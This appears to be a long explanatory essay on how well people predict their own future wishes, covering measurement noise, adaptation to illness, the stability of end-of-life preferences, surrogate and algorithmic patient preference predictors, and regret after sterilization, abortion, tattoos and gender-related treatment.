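Some of the absolute change in these studies may be noise, and its size can be calculated. Suppose someone's true score stays the same, the error in each of her two answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent. The difference between the answers then has a standard deviation of σ√2. The average size of a bell-curve variable with a mean of zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so the average absolute difference is

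σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π,

or about 1.13σ. Asking more people or averaging over more traits doesn't remove it, because every difference counts as positive.

This noise affects predictions much less than test scores, so even an objective test can make accurate forecasters look wrong. If a student has a 60% chance of getting each question right, her scores on two ten-question quizzes will differ by about 1.7 points on average, even if she learns and forgets nothing in between. She would be correct to predict no change in her knowledge, but she would seem to have underestimated the change in her performance.

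People predicted an average change of 0.82 points in life satisfaction, and the observed average was 0.97. Noise could explain this 0.15-point gap. If true changes and errors both follow bell curves, their variances add, so noise with a standard deviation of about half a point would be enough to raise a true average change of 0.82 to 0.97. To rule this out, the single question about life satisfaction would need a test-retest reliability of roughly 0.9 or higher. Neither side in the dispute corrected for noise.

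The intraclass correlations in the 2013 paper have the same weakness, because noise lowers the correlation between two surveys roughly in proportion to the questionnaire's reliability. The predicted correlation was 0.65 and the actual one was 0.52. If the MIDUS questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.65 would appear as 0.52 (0.65 × 0.8). The predictors would then have been right about how much people change, and the reporters would have remembered too much change. With a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be about 0.58, and the predictors would still have expected too little change.

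Molouki and colleagues' second study allows a small test of this explanation, because it measured the same students' personalities over the same four months with two questionnaires. In a separate sample, the two-week reliability was 0.795 for the five-item questionnaire and 0.923 for the ten-item one. For people who had not changed, noise would produce an average difference of about 0.51 standard deviations on the five-item questionnaire and 0.31 on the ten-item one. If noise causes the apparent underestimation, the underestimation should be smaller on the ten-item questionnaire.

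People generally underestimated how much they would change on every measure except the ten-item questionnaire. Molouki and colleagues note the discrepancy and call for more research, but they do not attribute it to noise. Noise is a plausible explanation but far from proven, since the evidence for it is one exception among six sets of results. The ten-item questionnaire also used a slider from 0 to 100, while the longer questionnaire used seven-point scales, and this difference may have affected both the predictions and the later answers.

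Noise in people's answers should largely cancel out when researchers count increases and decreases as opposites, so it doesn't account for the students' excessive optimism. It also doesn't easily explain why people expect less change than they remember, because they give both answers in a single sitting. The evidence that people expect too much improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underestimate the total amount of change. To settle whether they underestimate the total, researchers would need to measure how much answers differ over two weeks and subtract that from the long-run change.

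### Other countries, children and other people

The gap between remembered and expected change varies between cultures. In the four studies in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected to change less in the future than they remembered changing over the same length of time in the past, while Chinese participants remembered and expected similar amounts of change. The British participants also felt further from their past selves, and people seem to infer that they have changed more when the past feels more distant.

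In comparable national surveys, people remembered larger changes in life satisfaction than they expected, whether satisfaction rose or fell. The gap was 0.34 points in the United States and 0.16 points in Japan. Americans tended to remember their lives as worse ten years earlier, while Japanese people tended to remember theirs as better. Part of the difference between the countries may therefore come from how people view the past rather than how well they predict the future.

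Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between remembered and expected change. People like to think well of themselves and to feel that they know themselves, so they may resist the idea of becoming someone else. They may also find future changes hard to imagine and mistake this difficulty for evidence that the changes are unlikely. In the surveys of life satisfaction, Americans with higher self-esteem had a slightly larger gap, which supports the first explanation, but there was no such link in Japan.

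People who expect little change may sometimes be relying on a sensible general belief about how personality changes with age. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years but expected no further change in either trait. This resembles the average pattern in earlier research, in which openness rises until the end of adolescence and then levels off. It would be odd to call such a forecast an illusion merely because people predicted less change than they remembered.

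People may also expect too little change in their politics. Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, argue that people overestimate how similar their future attitudes will be to their present ones, and that this belief is connected to political polarization. Testing this would require comparing people's forecasts of their own opinions with the opinions they later hold.

Children, like adults, accept that they have changed but don't expect to change in future. *Forever young* (2024) found this in two studies of 256 children aged 4 to 11. A third study, with 83 children, did not find this pattern when the questions were about other people. Adults also tend to expect other people's tastes to change more than their own. This resembles the finding that people foresee other people's procrastination better than their own, but in the procrastination studies, unlike in the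 studies of tastes, researchers could check the forecasts against what people did. Expecting more change in others is more accurate only if others do change that much.

Three-year-olds usually insist that they will still want the same things when they are older. *Anchored in the present* reports four experiments with 233 children, in which three-year-olds correctly inferred what they would like in future if the researchers first prompted them to think about what they had liked in the past. They could apparently imagine having different tastes, but were less likely to do so when thinking about their present ones, which suggests that their main difficulty may be setting aside what they want now.

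## Forecasting wishes about illness, disability and the end of life

In an advance directive, a person writes down which treatments she would accept or refuse if she could no longer make decisions. In one study, researchers asked participants to imagine that a major stroke had left them in a coma on a breathing machine and that, after a few months, the doctor thought they were unlikely to wake. Participants were asked whether the staff should try to revive them if their heart stopped.

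The nurse may have cared for patients in that condition, but she has never been in it. If the coma is permanent, she will have no later feelings or wishes to predict, and her answer mainly expresses what she values now. Her task is harder for conditions in which she would be awake, such as kidney failure, paralysis or moderate brain damage, because she has to guess how that life would feel and whether she would still want what she wants today. *Value Awareness* (Fischhoff and Barnato, 2019) criticizes advance directive policies for assuming that people will choose appropriately once they have the relevant information. She can learn from a leaflet how often dialysis patients need treatment, but not how much she would mind it.

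### Life on dialysis and with a colostomy

Dialysis patients have failed kidneys, and most spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested whether patients exaggerate how well they are doing. For a week, 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education carried handheld computers that beeped at random times, and recorded their mood at each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, everyone estimated their typical mood and imagined life on dialysis, and the patients also imagined never having been ill.

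| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about one point and make it negative on average. The recorded moods of dialysis patients and healthy people differed by only 0.13 points, which could be chance. With so few people, a true difference of about 0.3 would also fit the data, but even that is less than a third of what healthy people expected. Patients made a similar mistake in expecting good health to make them much happier than the healthy people actually were.

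Only about a third of the patients approached agreed to take part, but those who declined reported a similar average mood on a short questionnaire. A more serious limitation is that the forecasts and the reports came from different people, as in the studies of breakups and tenure. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) cites a study that avoided this problem by following patients waiting for a kidney transplant. The patients expected a larger improvement in well-being than they later reported.

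Even people who have had a condition may misjudge it. After a colostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. *Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 95 people with a colostomy, 100 people whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. It used the time trade-off method, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to be healthy. Someone who would exchange ten years with a colostomy for eight in full health values life with a colostomy at 0.8. Former patients gave values close to the public's and much lower than current patients'. According to *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, former patients' values were 0.20 lower than current patients', which is equivalent to giving up two more years in ten.

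*Misremembering colostomies?* suggests that former patients were applying a theory about how the colostomy must have affected them, but some may have been remembering correctly. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless*, followed new patients for six months and found that those with permanent colostomies grew more satisfied with their lives, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, the permanent group's quality of life rose from 5.57 to 6.89, and the other group's fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Former patients all had reversible colostomies, so they may have had a worse time than many current patients. This evidence is thin, since only 33 patients gave both first and last ratings.

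People who have just become disabled can also be too optimistic. Peeters and colleagues asked people who had recently lost a limb to predict their well-being three months later. The 32 who provided full ratings averaged 56.2 at the start, predicted 63.4 and later reported 56.1. New colostomy patients expected a gain of about ten points in a month and gained about four. Perhaps these patients had already done much of their adapting before the first survey and expected to continue at the same pace. People don't underestimate adaptation at every stage, but they seem to have a poor sense of how much they will adapt and when.

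### Adaptation, rating scales and changed values

The simplest explanation for healthy people's gloomy predictions about illness and disability is that they don't foresee how they would adapt, partly because they overlook their own ability to cope. But patients, like new parents, may also use rating scales differently from other people, in which case equal ratings would reflect different moods.

Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it. In their other research, the gap was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined, and it persisted on scales that people could not easily recalibrate. Research on pain gives another reason for doubt. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that people with pain rated it as worse than other people did. If illness merely led people to give higher ratings, pain patients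 should have given higher ratings too.

The questions themselves probably explain part of the gap. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, argue that measurement methods probably cause most of the differences between patients and healthy people. A meta-analysis described in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia* found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions, although the results depended on the method. When patients rated their own condition and the public rated a hypothetical one, patients gave higher values. Focalism could explain this, because the public had only the disease to think about.

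Patients and the public sometimes value an illness differently even when they judge the same description. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients valued life with severe bowel disease at 0.73 and the public at 0.65. For mild disease, the values were 0.87 and 0.88. People may therefore be reasonably good at imagining mild illness but worse at imagining the severe illness that most advance directives cover.

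Illness may also change what people value. Someone who can no longer run may come to care less about sport and more about reading to her grandchildren. Her mood could return to normal for this reason, or because she has learned to cope with losing something she still wants. Researchers can't tell which from records of mood, but the difference matters to someone writing a directive. If she is only wrong about how she would feel, accurate information about patients' moods could correct her forecast. If her values will change, she could know exactly how cheerful she would be on dialysis and still refuse it today, because a life without sport does not seem worth having. Riis and colleagues also note that healthy people may fear illness for its effects on meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood.

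The dialysis study is strong evidence that healthy people overestimate the misery of at least one serious condition. It doesn't show how many of them would change their minds about treatment, because it measured moods rather than choices.

### Do treatment wishes last?

When doctors follow an old directive, they assume that the patient's wishes have not changed, which is the persistence baseline. Research on whether patients change their minds therefore measures how accurate that assumption is. It rarely measures how well patients predict their own future wishes, because hardly anyone asks them how likely they think they are to change their minds.

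*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked the same people about their wishes more than once. According to a summary in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, most patients' wishes were stable, even when their health changed, but about 30% of patients changed theirs. Changes to written instructions seem to be rarer. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older Americans, or 12%, changed whether they asked to limit treatment in a living will over eight years. Others may have changed their minds without revising the document.

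In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, covering 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their wishes.

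However, the review counted anyone who changed an answer at least once, and that number tends to rise with each additional round even if nobody's underlying wish changes. Suppose a patient always wants resuscitation, but on any given day has a 10% chance of answering "no" because she is tired or misreads the question. If researchers ask her twice, her answers have an 18% chance of differing. If they ask her seven times, the most in any of these studies, the chance is 52%. Random errors like these could make about half the patients in a study appear to change their wishes.

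Murali and colleagues also found no association between a study's length and how many patients' stated wishes changed. If wishes drifted gradually, longer studies should have found more change. The pattern fits wishes or answers that fluctuate from one occasion to the next, although 15 studies are too few to be sure. Fluctuation causes a different problem for a directive than drift does, because the directive's contents may depend on the day the patient signed it, and updating it every few years would not help much.

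The stability of a wish also depends on its type. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important various goals were to them. Only 61% gave a consistent answer about extending life, compared with 86% about being comfortable. The share who considered extending life important fell from 43% to 32% and then recovered to 39%, so the group figures understate how much individuals changed.

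Illness seems to shift some wishes, but not in a consistent direction. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients with poorer well-being were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution, but in a third, such patients were less likely to change their minds. In one trial, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. These patients may have kept the same values but been wrong about their chances. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule, such as "I will want more treatment when I am ill", that a healthy person could use to correct her directive.

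### Asking a relative

Many people never write a directive, and those who do can't cover every situation. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed.

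Talking about treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy in that review either, but other evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies on cognitive impairment, found a median accuracy of 71%. In one of its studies, of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. Surrogates may also be influenced by their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

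Even these modest percentages can overstate surrogates' skill, because some questions are easy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a doctor who assumed that everyone did would have been right more often. The surrogates' skill relative to that assumption, which is one minus the ratio of the two error rates, was 1 − 4/2.5, or −0.6.

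Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similar rule on a wider range of cases. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. The rule, which uses no information about the individual patient, was right 78.5% of the time, while surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the cases that could be compared were easier.

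### Predicting wishes with statistics and language models

That result encouraged researchers to propose a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first one built with machine learning. The study used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, reaching up to 70.6% accuracy.

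How impressive that is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 60% did, a model that always predicted "yes" would be wrong 40% of the time, and the best model's skill would be 1 − 29.4/40, or about 0.27. If 70% did, its skill would be close to zero. The models' greater accuracy than the partners shows that they could be useful, but not that their predictions reflect much about any one person.

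Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and train a language model on a patient's own writing and records, creating a digital persona that would answer as the patient would. By April 2026 they had not finished or formally tested a full prototype, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the others.

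The available figures look similar, but they measure different things.

| Predictor | What it was compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's earlier answer | The patient's later answer | About 70% |
| Surrogates | The patient's present answer about a hypothetical illness | 68% |
| Machine-learning model | The participant's present answer about resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |

The surrogates and the model were predicting what a person says now about a future illness, which is what she would write in a directive, rather than what she would want once she was ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes this distinction and points out that it limits both human and AI predictions.

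A rough calculation shows how much changing wishes reduce the accuracy of predictions. It assumes that the choice is between yes and no, that the model matches 70.6% of present answers, that 70% of present answers match later ones, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The model will then match the later answer when both steps are right or both are wrong, which happens about 58% of the time (0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3). For surrogates the figure is about 57%. The patient's own earlier statement would match 70% of the time, making it the best of the three on these numbers. A model trained on how people's wishes change during an illness could in principle do better, but the Swiss model was not designed to.

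Nobody can fully check these predictions against the wishes that matter most. Earp and colleagues explain that an incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They suggest using earlier information to predict the wishes of people who are close to losing capacity, then asking those people shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

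Critics also object to how the predictors reach their answers. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a prediction from race, age or income threatens a patient's autonomy, because treatment should reflect her own values. Basing the prediction on her own words would partly meet that objection but raise concerns about privacy. Language models can also give different answers when someone rewords a question. Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that only testing can show whether people or models are more reliable.

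Surrogates may not treat accuracy as decisive. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should still determine how decisions were made. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on a guess about what the patient would have chosen.

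Bias in the training data is harder to detect than a wrong answer in a single case. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records may predict that a patient wants resuscitation when the records actually reflect a fear that doctors will give up on people like her too soon. Testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal the mistake.

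## Regret after irreversible choices made young

If the nurse comes to hate the island, she can repay the money and leave. Other choices are much harder to undo, and someone who makes one at 25 is predicting what she will want for decades. Doctors have long worried that patients who are sterilized young will come to regret it. *Sterilization in the childfree population* (Parker, Bryant and Morse, 2023) reports that American obstetricians in the 1970s multiplied a woman's age by her number of children and considered the operation appropriate only if the result was at least 120. A 30-year-old needed four children, and a woman with none could never qualify. Follow-up studies can measure how often patients regret the operation, but the answer depends on what counts as regret.

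### Wishing, asking and acting

After tubal sterilization, an operation that closes or cuts the fallopian tubes, a woman may wish she had chosen differently, ask about reversing the operation, or have it reversed. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization covered all three among 11,232 women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987. Schmidt and colleagues (2000) counted requests and reversals in *Requesting information about and obtaining reversal after tubal sterilization*. Jamieson and colleagues analyzed whether women thought they had made a good choice, in a study summarized by the Guttmacher Institute. For *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026) used the National Survey of Family Growth, which takes a representative sample of Americans and interviews each participant once.

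| What researchers counted | Share of sterilized women |
|---|---|
| Said within 5 years that it was not a good choice | 7% |
| Asked about reversal within 14 years | 14.3% |
| Had a reversal within 14 years | 1.1% |
| Definitely or probably wanted a reversal, 2022–23 | 21.3% |
| Definitely wanted a reversal, 2022–23 | 13.5% |

The number of reversals greatly understates regret, because a woman has to find a surgeon, pay for the operation and accept that it may fail. The number of women who want a reversal can overstate it. A woman who was sterilized at 27 while married to a violent man may want a child with a new husband at 36 and still think she made the right choice at 27. In the 2002 survey, NEJM Clinician reports, about 24% said they would want a reversal if it could be done safely, but that wording removes one of the main reasons to say no.

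Regret also takes time to appear. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), which presented early results from the Collaborative Review, reported that 2.0% of women regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. The long-term figures are cumulative, so they include women who expressed regret once but later stopped feeling it.

### Sterilization before and after thirty

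*Poststerilization regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) found that 20.3% of women who were sterilized at 30 or younger expressed regret within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of women who were older. The younger women were about three and a half times as likely to express regret, but the ratio fell to 1.9 after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, so much of the apparent effect of age came from other differences between the groups.

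One such difference was how recently they had given birth. The table shows regret among the younger women only.

| Time since youngest child's birth | Regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 22.3% |
| 2–3 years | 16.2% |
| 4–7 years | 11.3% |
| 8 years or more | 8.3% |
| No births | 6.3% |

Projection bias could explain part of this pattern, since a woman exhausted by a newborn may underestimate how much she will want another child once she is sleeping again. But the women also differed in other ways. A 29-year-old whose youngest child is eight has had years to consider whether she wants another, and that child has survived infancy.

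Young women with no children had about the same rate of regret as women over 30. Many doctors at the time would not sterilize a childless woman, so those who got the operation were probably unusually determined, and their low rate may not apply to every childless 25-year-old who asks today. By contrast, Chiang and colleagues found in the national survey that from 2006 to 2019, childless women had far higher odds of wanting a reversal than mothers did. But fewer than 1% of the sterilized women in that sample, roughly 30 people, were childless, and some of them may have had the operation for medical reasons.

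The size of the age effect depends on how regret is measured. A review of 19 articles, *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), found that women sterilized at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as those sterilized later to express regret, but about eight times as likely to have a reversal or an evaluation for in vitro fertilization. A woman who regrets her sterilization at 32 still has time to act on that regret, which is usually no longer true at 46.

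Researchers also disagree about whether age at sterilization or age at the interview matters. In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, Danvers and Evans (2022) counted women as regretting the operation if they had had it reversed or definitely wanted to. The rate was 12.6% among women who had the operation at 21 to 30 and 6.7% among those who were older when they had it. After adjustment, only age at the interview was significantly associated with regret, which became less common as women got older. Chiang and colleagues used more years of the survey and also counted women who "probably" wanted a reversal. They still found about twice the odds of regret among women who had the operation at 30 or younger.

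Both studies could be right about what they measured. If a woman regrets her sterilization at 33 and no longer minds at 45, the Collaborative Review would count her as regretting it, but a survey that interviewed her only at 45 would not. One interview also can't fully separate the effects of age at the operation, age at the interview and the years between, because any two of these numbers determine the third.

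*Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India* found that the odds of regret did not differ significantly by age at sterilization. They were almost equal for women who had the operation before 25, at 25 to 29, and at 30 or later. Women who rated their care as bad had about three times the odds of regret of those who rated it very good, although women who regret an operation may also remember the care as worse.

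### New partners, pressure and poor advice

People can regret a permanent choice even when they predicted their own wishes correctly. *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America* notes that wanting to reverse a sterilization is associated with events that people generally can't foresee, such as the end of one relationship and the start of another. A woman may predict correctly that she will never want another child with her husband, and be wrong only about staying married to him. Younger people have more years ahead for such events to happen, so they would regret permanent choices more often even if they knew themselves as well as older people do.

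Some risk factors for regret can be identified before the operation. In Jamieson and colleagues' analysis, women who had the operation at 30 or younger were 2.2 times as likely to regret it. Women whose partner had wanted it more than they did were 2.7 times as likely, and those who reported conflict in the relationship were 2.4 to 3.1 times as likely. Women in these last two groups may have predicted their own wishes accurately but given in to their partner's. Black women were also more likely to express regret. Chiang and colleagues connect such differences to a history of forced sterilization and to unequal access to care, including a 30-day wait for patients with public insurance.

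The evidence is mixed on whether poor advice explains regret about sterilization. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of people who had reviewed the required federal consent form still thought the operation was reversible. But American Family Physician (2002) reports that none of the women in Jamieson and colleagues' analysis said they regretted it because they had misunderstood that it was permanent. Their reasons included wanting another child, the death of a child and medical problems.

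### Vasectomy

Men, too, are more likely to want children after sterilization than to have it reversed. *Vasectomy demographics and postvasectomy desire for future children* (2013) estimated that 19.6% of American men with a vasectomy wanted children in future, but only 2.0% had had a reversal. Holman, Wisniewski and colleagues used hospital records to follow men in Western Australia for up to 15 years in *Population-based outcomes after 28 246 in-hospital vasectomies and 1902 vasovasostomies* (2000). The share who had a reversal leveled off at 2.4% overall and 11.1% among men who had the vasectomy at 20 to 24. Men who were single, divorced or separated at the time of the vasectomy were also much more likely to have it reversed.

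Among men who reversed a vasectomy, those who were younger when they had it waited a median of ten years before the reversal, according to *Patient characteristics associated with vasectomy reversal* (1999). Reversal is less likely to lead to pregnancy the longer a man waits. A 2026 American guideline, *Fertility Restoration After Vasectomy* by Schlegel, Clark and colleagues, reproduces results in which about three-quarters of couples achieved a pregnancy when the reversal came within two years of the vasectomy, compared with 43% at ten years and 30% at fifteen or more.

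Few vasectomy studies cover men without children. An article from the Cleveland Clinic describes 68 such men who had vasectomies there between 2004 and 2017. Researchers could trace 53 of them, and after an average of about six years, none had sought advice about restoring his fertility. If the true rate were 5%, there would be a 7% chance of finding no cases among 53 men. The average age at vasectomy was 38.7, so the study provides little evidence about men in their early twenties.

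### After the 2022 abortion ruling

In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Ellison, Brown-Podgorski and Morgan (2024), in *Changes in Permanent Contraception Procedures Among Young Adults Following the Dobbs Decision*, studied medical records of patients aged 18 to 30. Their model implies that sterilizations immediately rose about a quarter among women and about half among men, above an already rising trend. Strasser, Schenk and colleagues (2025), in *Tubal Sterilization And Vasectomy Increased Among US Young Adults*, found larger increases in states likely to ban abortion, and young adults told the researchers they feared losing control over their bodies.

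Fear could lead some people to choose a permanent operation because of a temporary state of mind, much as cold weather influences people buying coats. But a ban may last for decades, in which case the fear is a good reason to have the operation. Ellison and colleagues add that some people may have brought forward an operation they already wanted. The new patients also weren't all young and childless. *Changes in tubal permanent contraception rates in South Carolina* (Mateu, Lowing and colleagues, 2026) found that sterilizations kept rising for a year after the ruling. Across the two years studied, the average patient was about 33 and had given birth about three times.

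It is too early to know how many will regret it, because the first patients are only about four years past their operations and most regret in the Collaborative Review appeared later than that. Reversals will be a poor measure of regret for many of them, because surgeons now often remove the tubes completely, which leaves IVF as the only way to become pregnant.

### People who want no children

Parker and colleagues surveyed childfree Americans who had sought sterilization. Most participants were under 30. Of the 149 who had already been sterilized when they answered, 98% said they had never regretted it. But the researchers recruited through social media, including Reddit's childfree forum, and may have missed people who came to want children, since they have little reason to stay in such a forum.

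Someone who says at 20 that she wants no children has committed herself to much less than someone who has been sterilized, so she is probably more likely to change her mind. People also change in the other direction. Alison Gemmill's *From Some to None?* (2019) traced the expectations of American women who remained childless and found that many had expected to have children when they were younger.

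In a representative survey in Michigan, the psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found no evidence that people aged 70 and over who never wanted children regretted their lives more than parents did. This is reassuring about people who kept to their decision, but the survey would have counted anyone who changed their mind and had a child as a parent.

### Tattoos

Tattoos are permanent unless removed with a series of laser treatments, but a bad one rarely has a large effect on someone's life. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 32% of American adults had a tattoo, and 24% of those said they regretted at least one. Most tattooed adults had more than one, so the share of tattoos that people regret could be much lower. If everyone with a tattoo had three, and was equally and independently likely to regret each one, people would regret only about 9% of their tattoos.

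People report regret about tattoos more often than the women in Jamieson and colleagues' analysis did about sterilization. People may think harder before surgery than before getting a tattoo. They may also find it easier to admit regretting a tattoo, because doing so doesn't call their marriage or their life without children into question. If so, questionnaires will miss more regret about the choices that matter most. Counting tattoo removals, like counting sterilization reversals, would miss people who dislike the result but don't think undoing it is worth the trouble.

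### Feelings about abortion over five years

The Turnaway Study followed women, aged about 25 on average, who had sought abortions at 30 American clinics between 2008 and 2010. In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020) analyzed 667 of these women who had an abortion. About half had found the decision difficult. A week after the abortion, an estimated 97.5% thought the decision was right, and 99% thought so after five years. Both positive and negative feelings faded during the first two years, and relief remained the most common emotion.

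These results are strong evidence against the claim that regret usually emerges later. Critics point out that only about 38% of the women invited agreed to take part, and that many left before the end. Women who expected to feel distressed may have been more likely to decline. Defenders of the research reply that regret could be common only if the women who declined or left were much more likely to feel it than those who stayed. The results also depend on what the women were asked, because a woman can feel sad or guilty about an abortion and still think it was right.

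### Gender-related treatment begun in adolescence

Some adolescents whose sense of their gender conflicts with their sex take drugs that suspend puberty, and then hormones whose effects are partly permanent. Many researchers measure how many patients continue treatment, which is only loosely related to regret. Patients may stop because of side effects, cost, hostility from others or a change in how they identify, and others may continue despite doubts.

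Studies of young people who take hormones for gender transition report widely varying rates of continuation. In the Netherlands, van der Loos and colleagues (2022) found that 98% of 720 people who had started puberty suppression as adolescents and gone on to hormones were still taking hormones at follow-up. The sample excluded anyone who had stopped before starting hormones. Among families using the US military's health insurance, Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that about 74% of those who started hormones before 18 were still getting them through that insurance after four years. Some of the rest may have been buying them elsewhere. Olson and colleagues (2024) asked 220 young North Americans directly about regret, about five years after they had started puberty blockers, and 9 of them (4%) reported it. Most of the 220 had lived in their chosen gender since childhood with their families'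 support.

Patients who lose contact with their clinic could change these figures. Wiepjes and colleagues (2018) studied mostly adult patients in Amsterdam and recorded regret in fewer than 1% of those who had their testicles or ovaries removed, but 36% of patients overall had lost contact with the clinic. If the same share of surgical patients was missing, and one in ten of the missing patients regretted the operation, the true rate would be around 4%.

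Systematic reviews have judged the wider evidence weak. For the Cass Review (2024), an independent inquiry for England's health service, researchers at the University of York rated only one of 50 studies of puberty blockers and one of 53 studies of hormones in adolescents as high quality. Reviews from McMaster University in 2025 rated the certainty of most findings as low or very low. These grades mainly concern benefits and harms, and few concern regret. "Very low" means the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimate, in either direction.

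People who support access to treatment point out that every study that measured regret found little of it, and that teenagers who wait go through puberty, which is also irreversible. People who want more restrictions reply that most follow-up lasts only a few years, that the Dutch clinics selected patients carefully, and that recent referrals include more girls and more adolescents with psychiatric conditions than earlier ones did. The existing data are compatible with both views. Low regret among carefully selected patients is weak evidence of how common regret would be if clinics selected patients differently.

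### People who were refused or who waited

Almost all these studies follow people who got what they asked for. To know whether a young person would have done better to wait, researchers would also need to follow similar people who did wait. Such people aren't hard to find, since 41% of the 312 respondents in Parker and colleagues' survey said they could not find a doctor willing to sterilize them. In *Vasectomy provider decision-making balancing autonomy and non-maleficence*, doctors described delaying or refusing the operation for some young men, so the men they did treat were a selected group.

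Few researchers have asked people who sought sterilization but did not have it about regret. In *Laparoscopic Salpingectomy Cancellations*, Masten, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 patients who had canceled a sterilization and found that eight still wanted it. In *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, Godcharles, Carney and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group, but looked at which contraceptives they used rather than regret.

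The Turnaway Study is the main exception, because it followed both women who had an abortion and women whom clinics had turned away for being slightly too far into pregnancy. Few of the women who had an abortion thought it was the wrong decision. Among those turned away, 65% still wished a week later that they could have had the abortion. That fell to 12% after the birth and 4% after five years.

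Research on the psychological immune system suggests that people are good at coming to accept what they can't change. Low regret may therefore mean that they predicted their wishes well, or only that they coped well with the result. It also doesn't show that the other women were unharmed by being refused. A mother who loves her five-year-old may find she can't wish the child away, yet still be poorer or tied to a man she wanted to leave.

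### How well age predicts regret

In the American data from the Collaborative Review, women who had the operation at 30 or younger were more likely to regret it, but age is a poor way to predict which women will.

| | Expressed regret within 14 years | Never did |
|---|---|---|
| 50 women aged 30 or younger | 10 | 40 |
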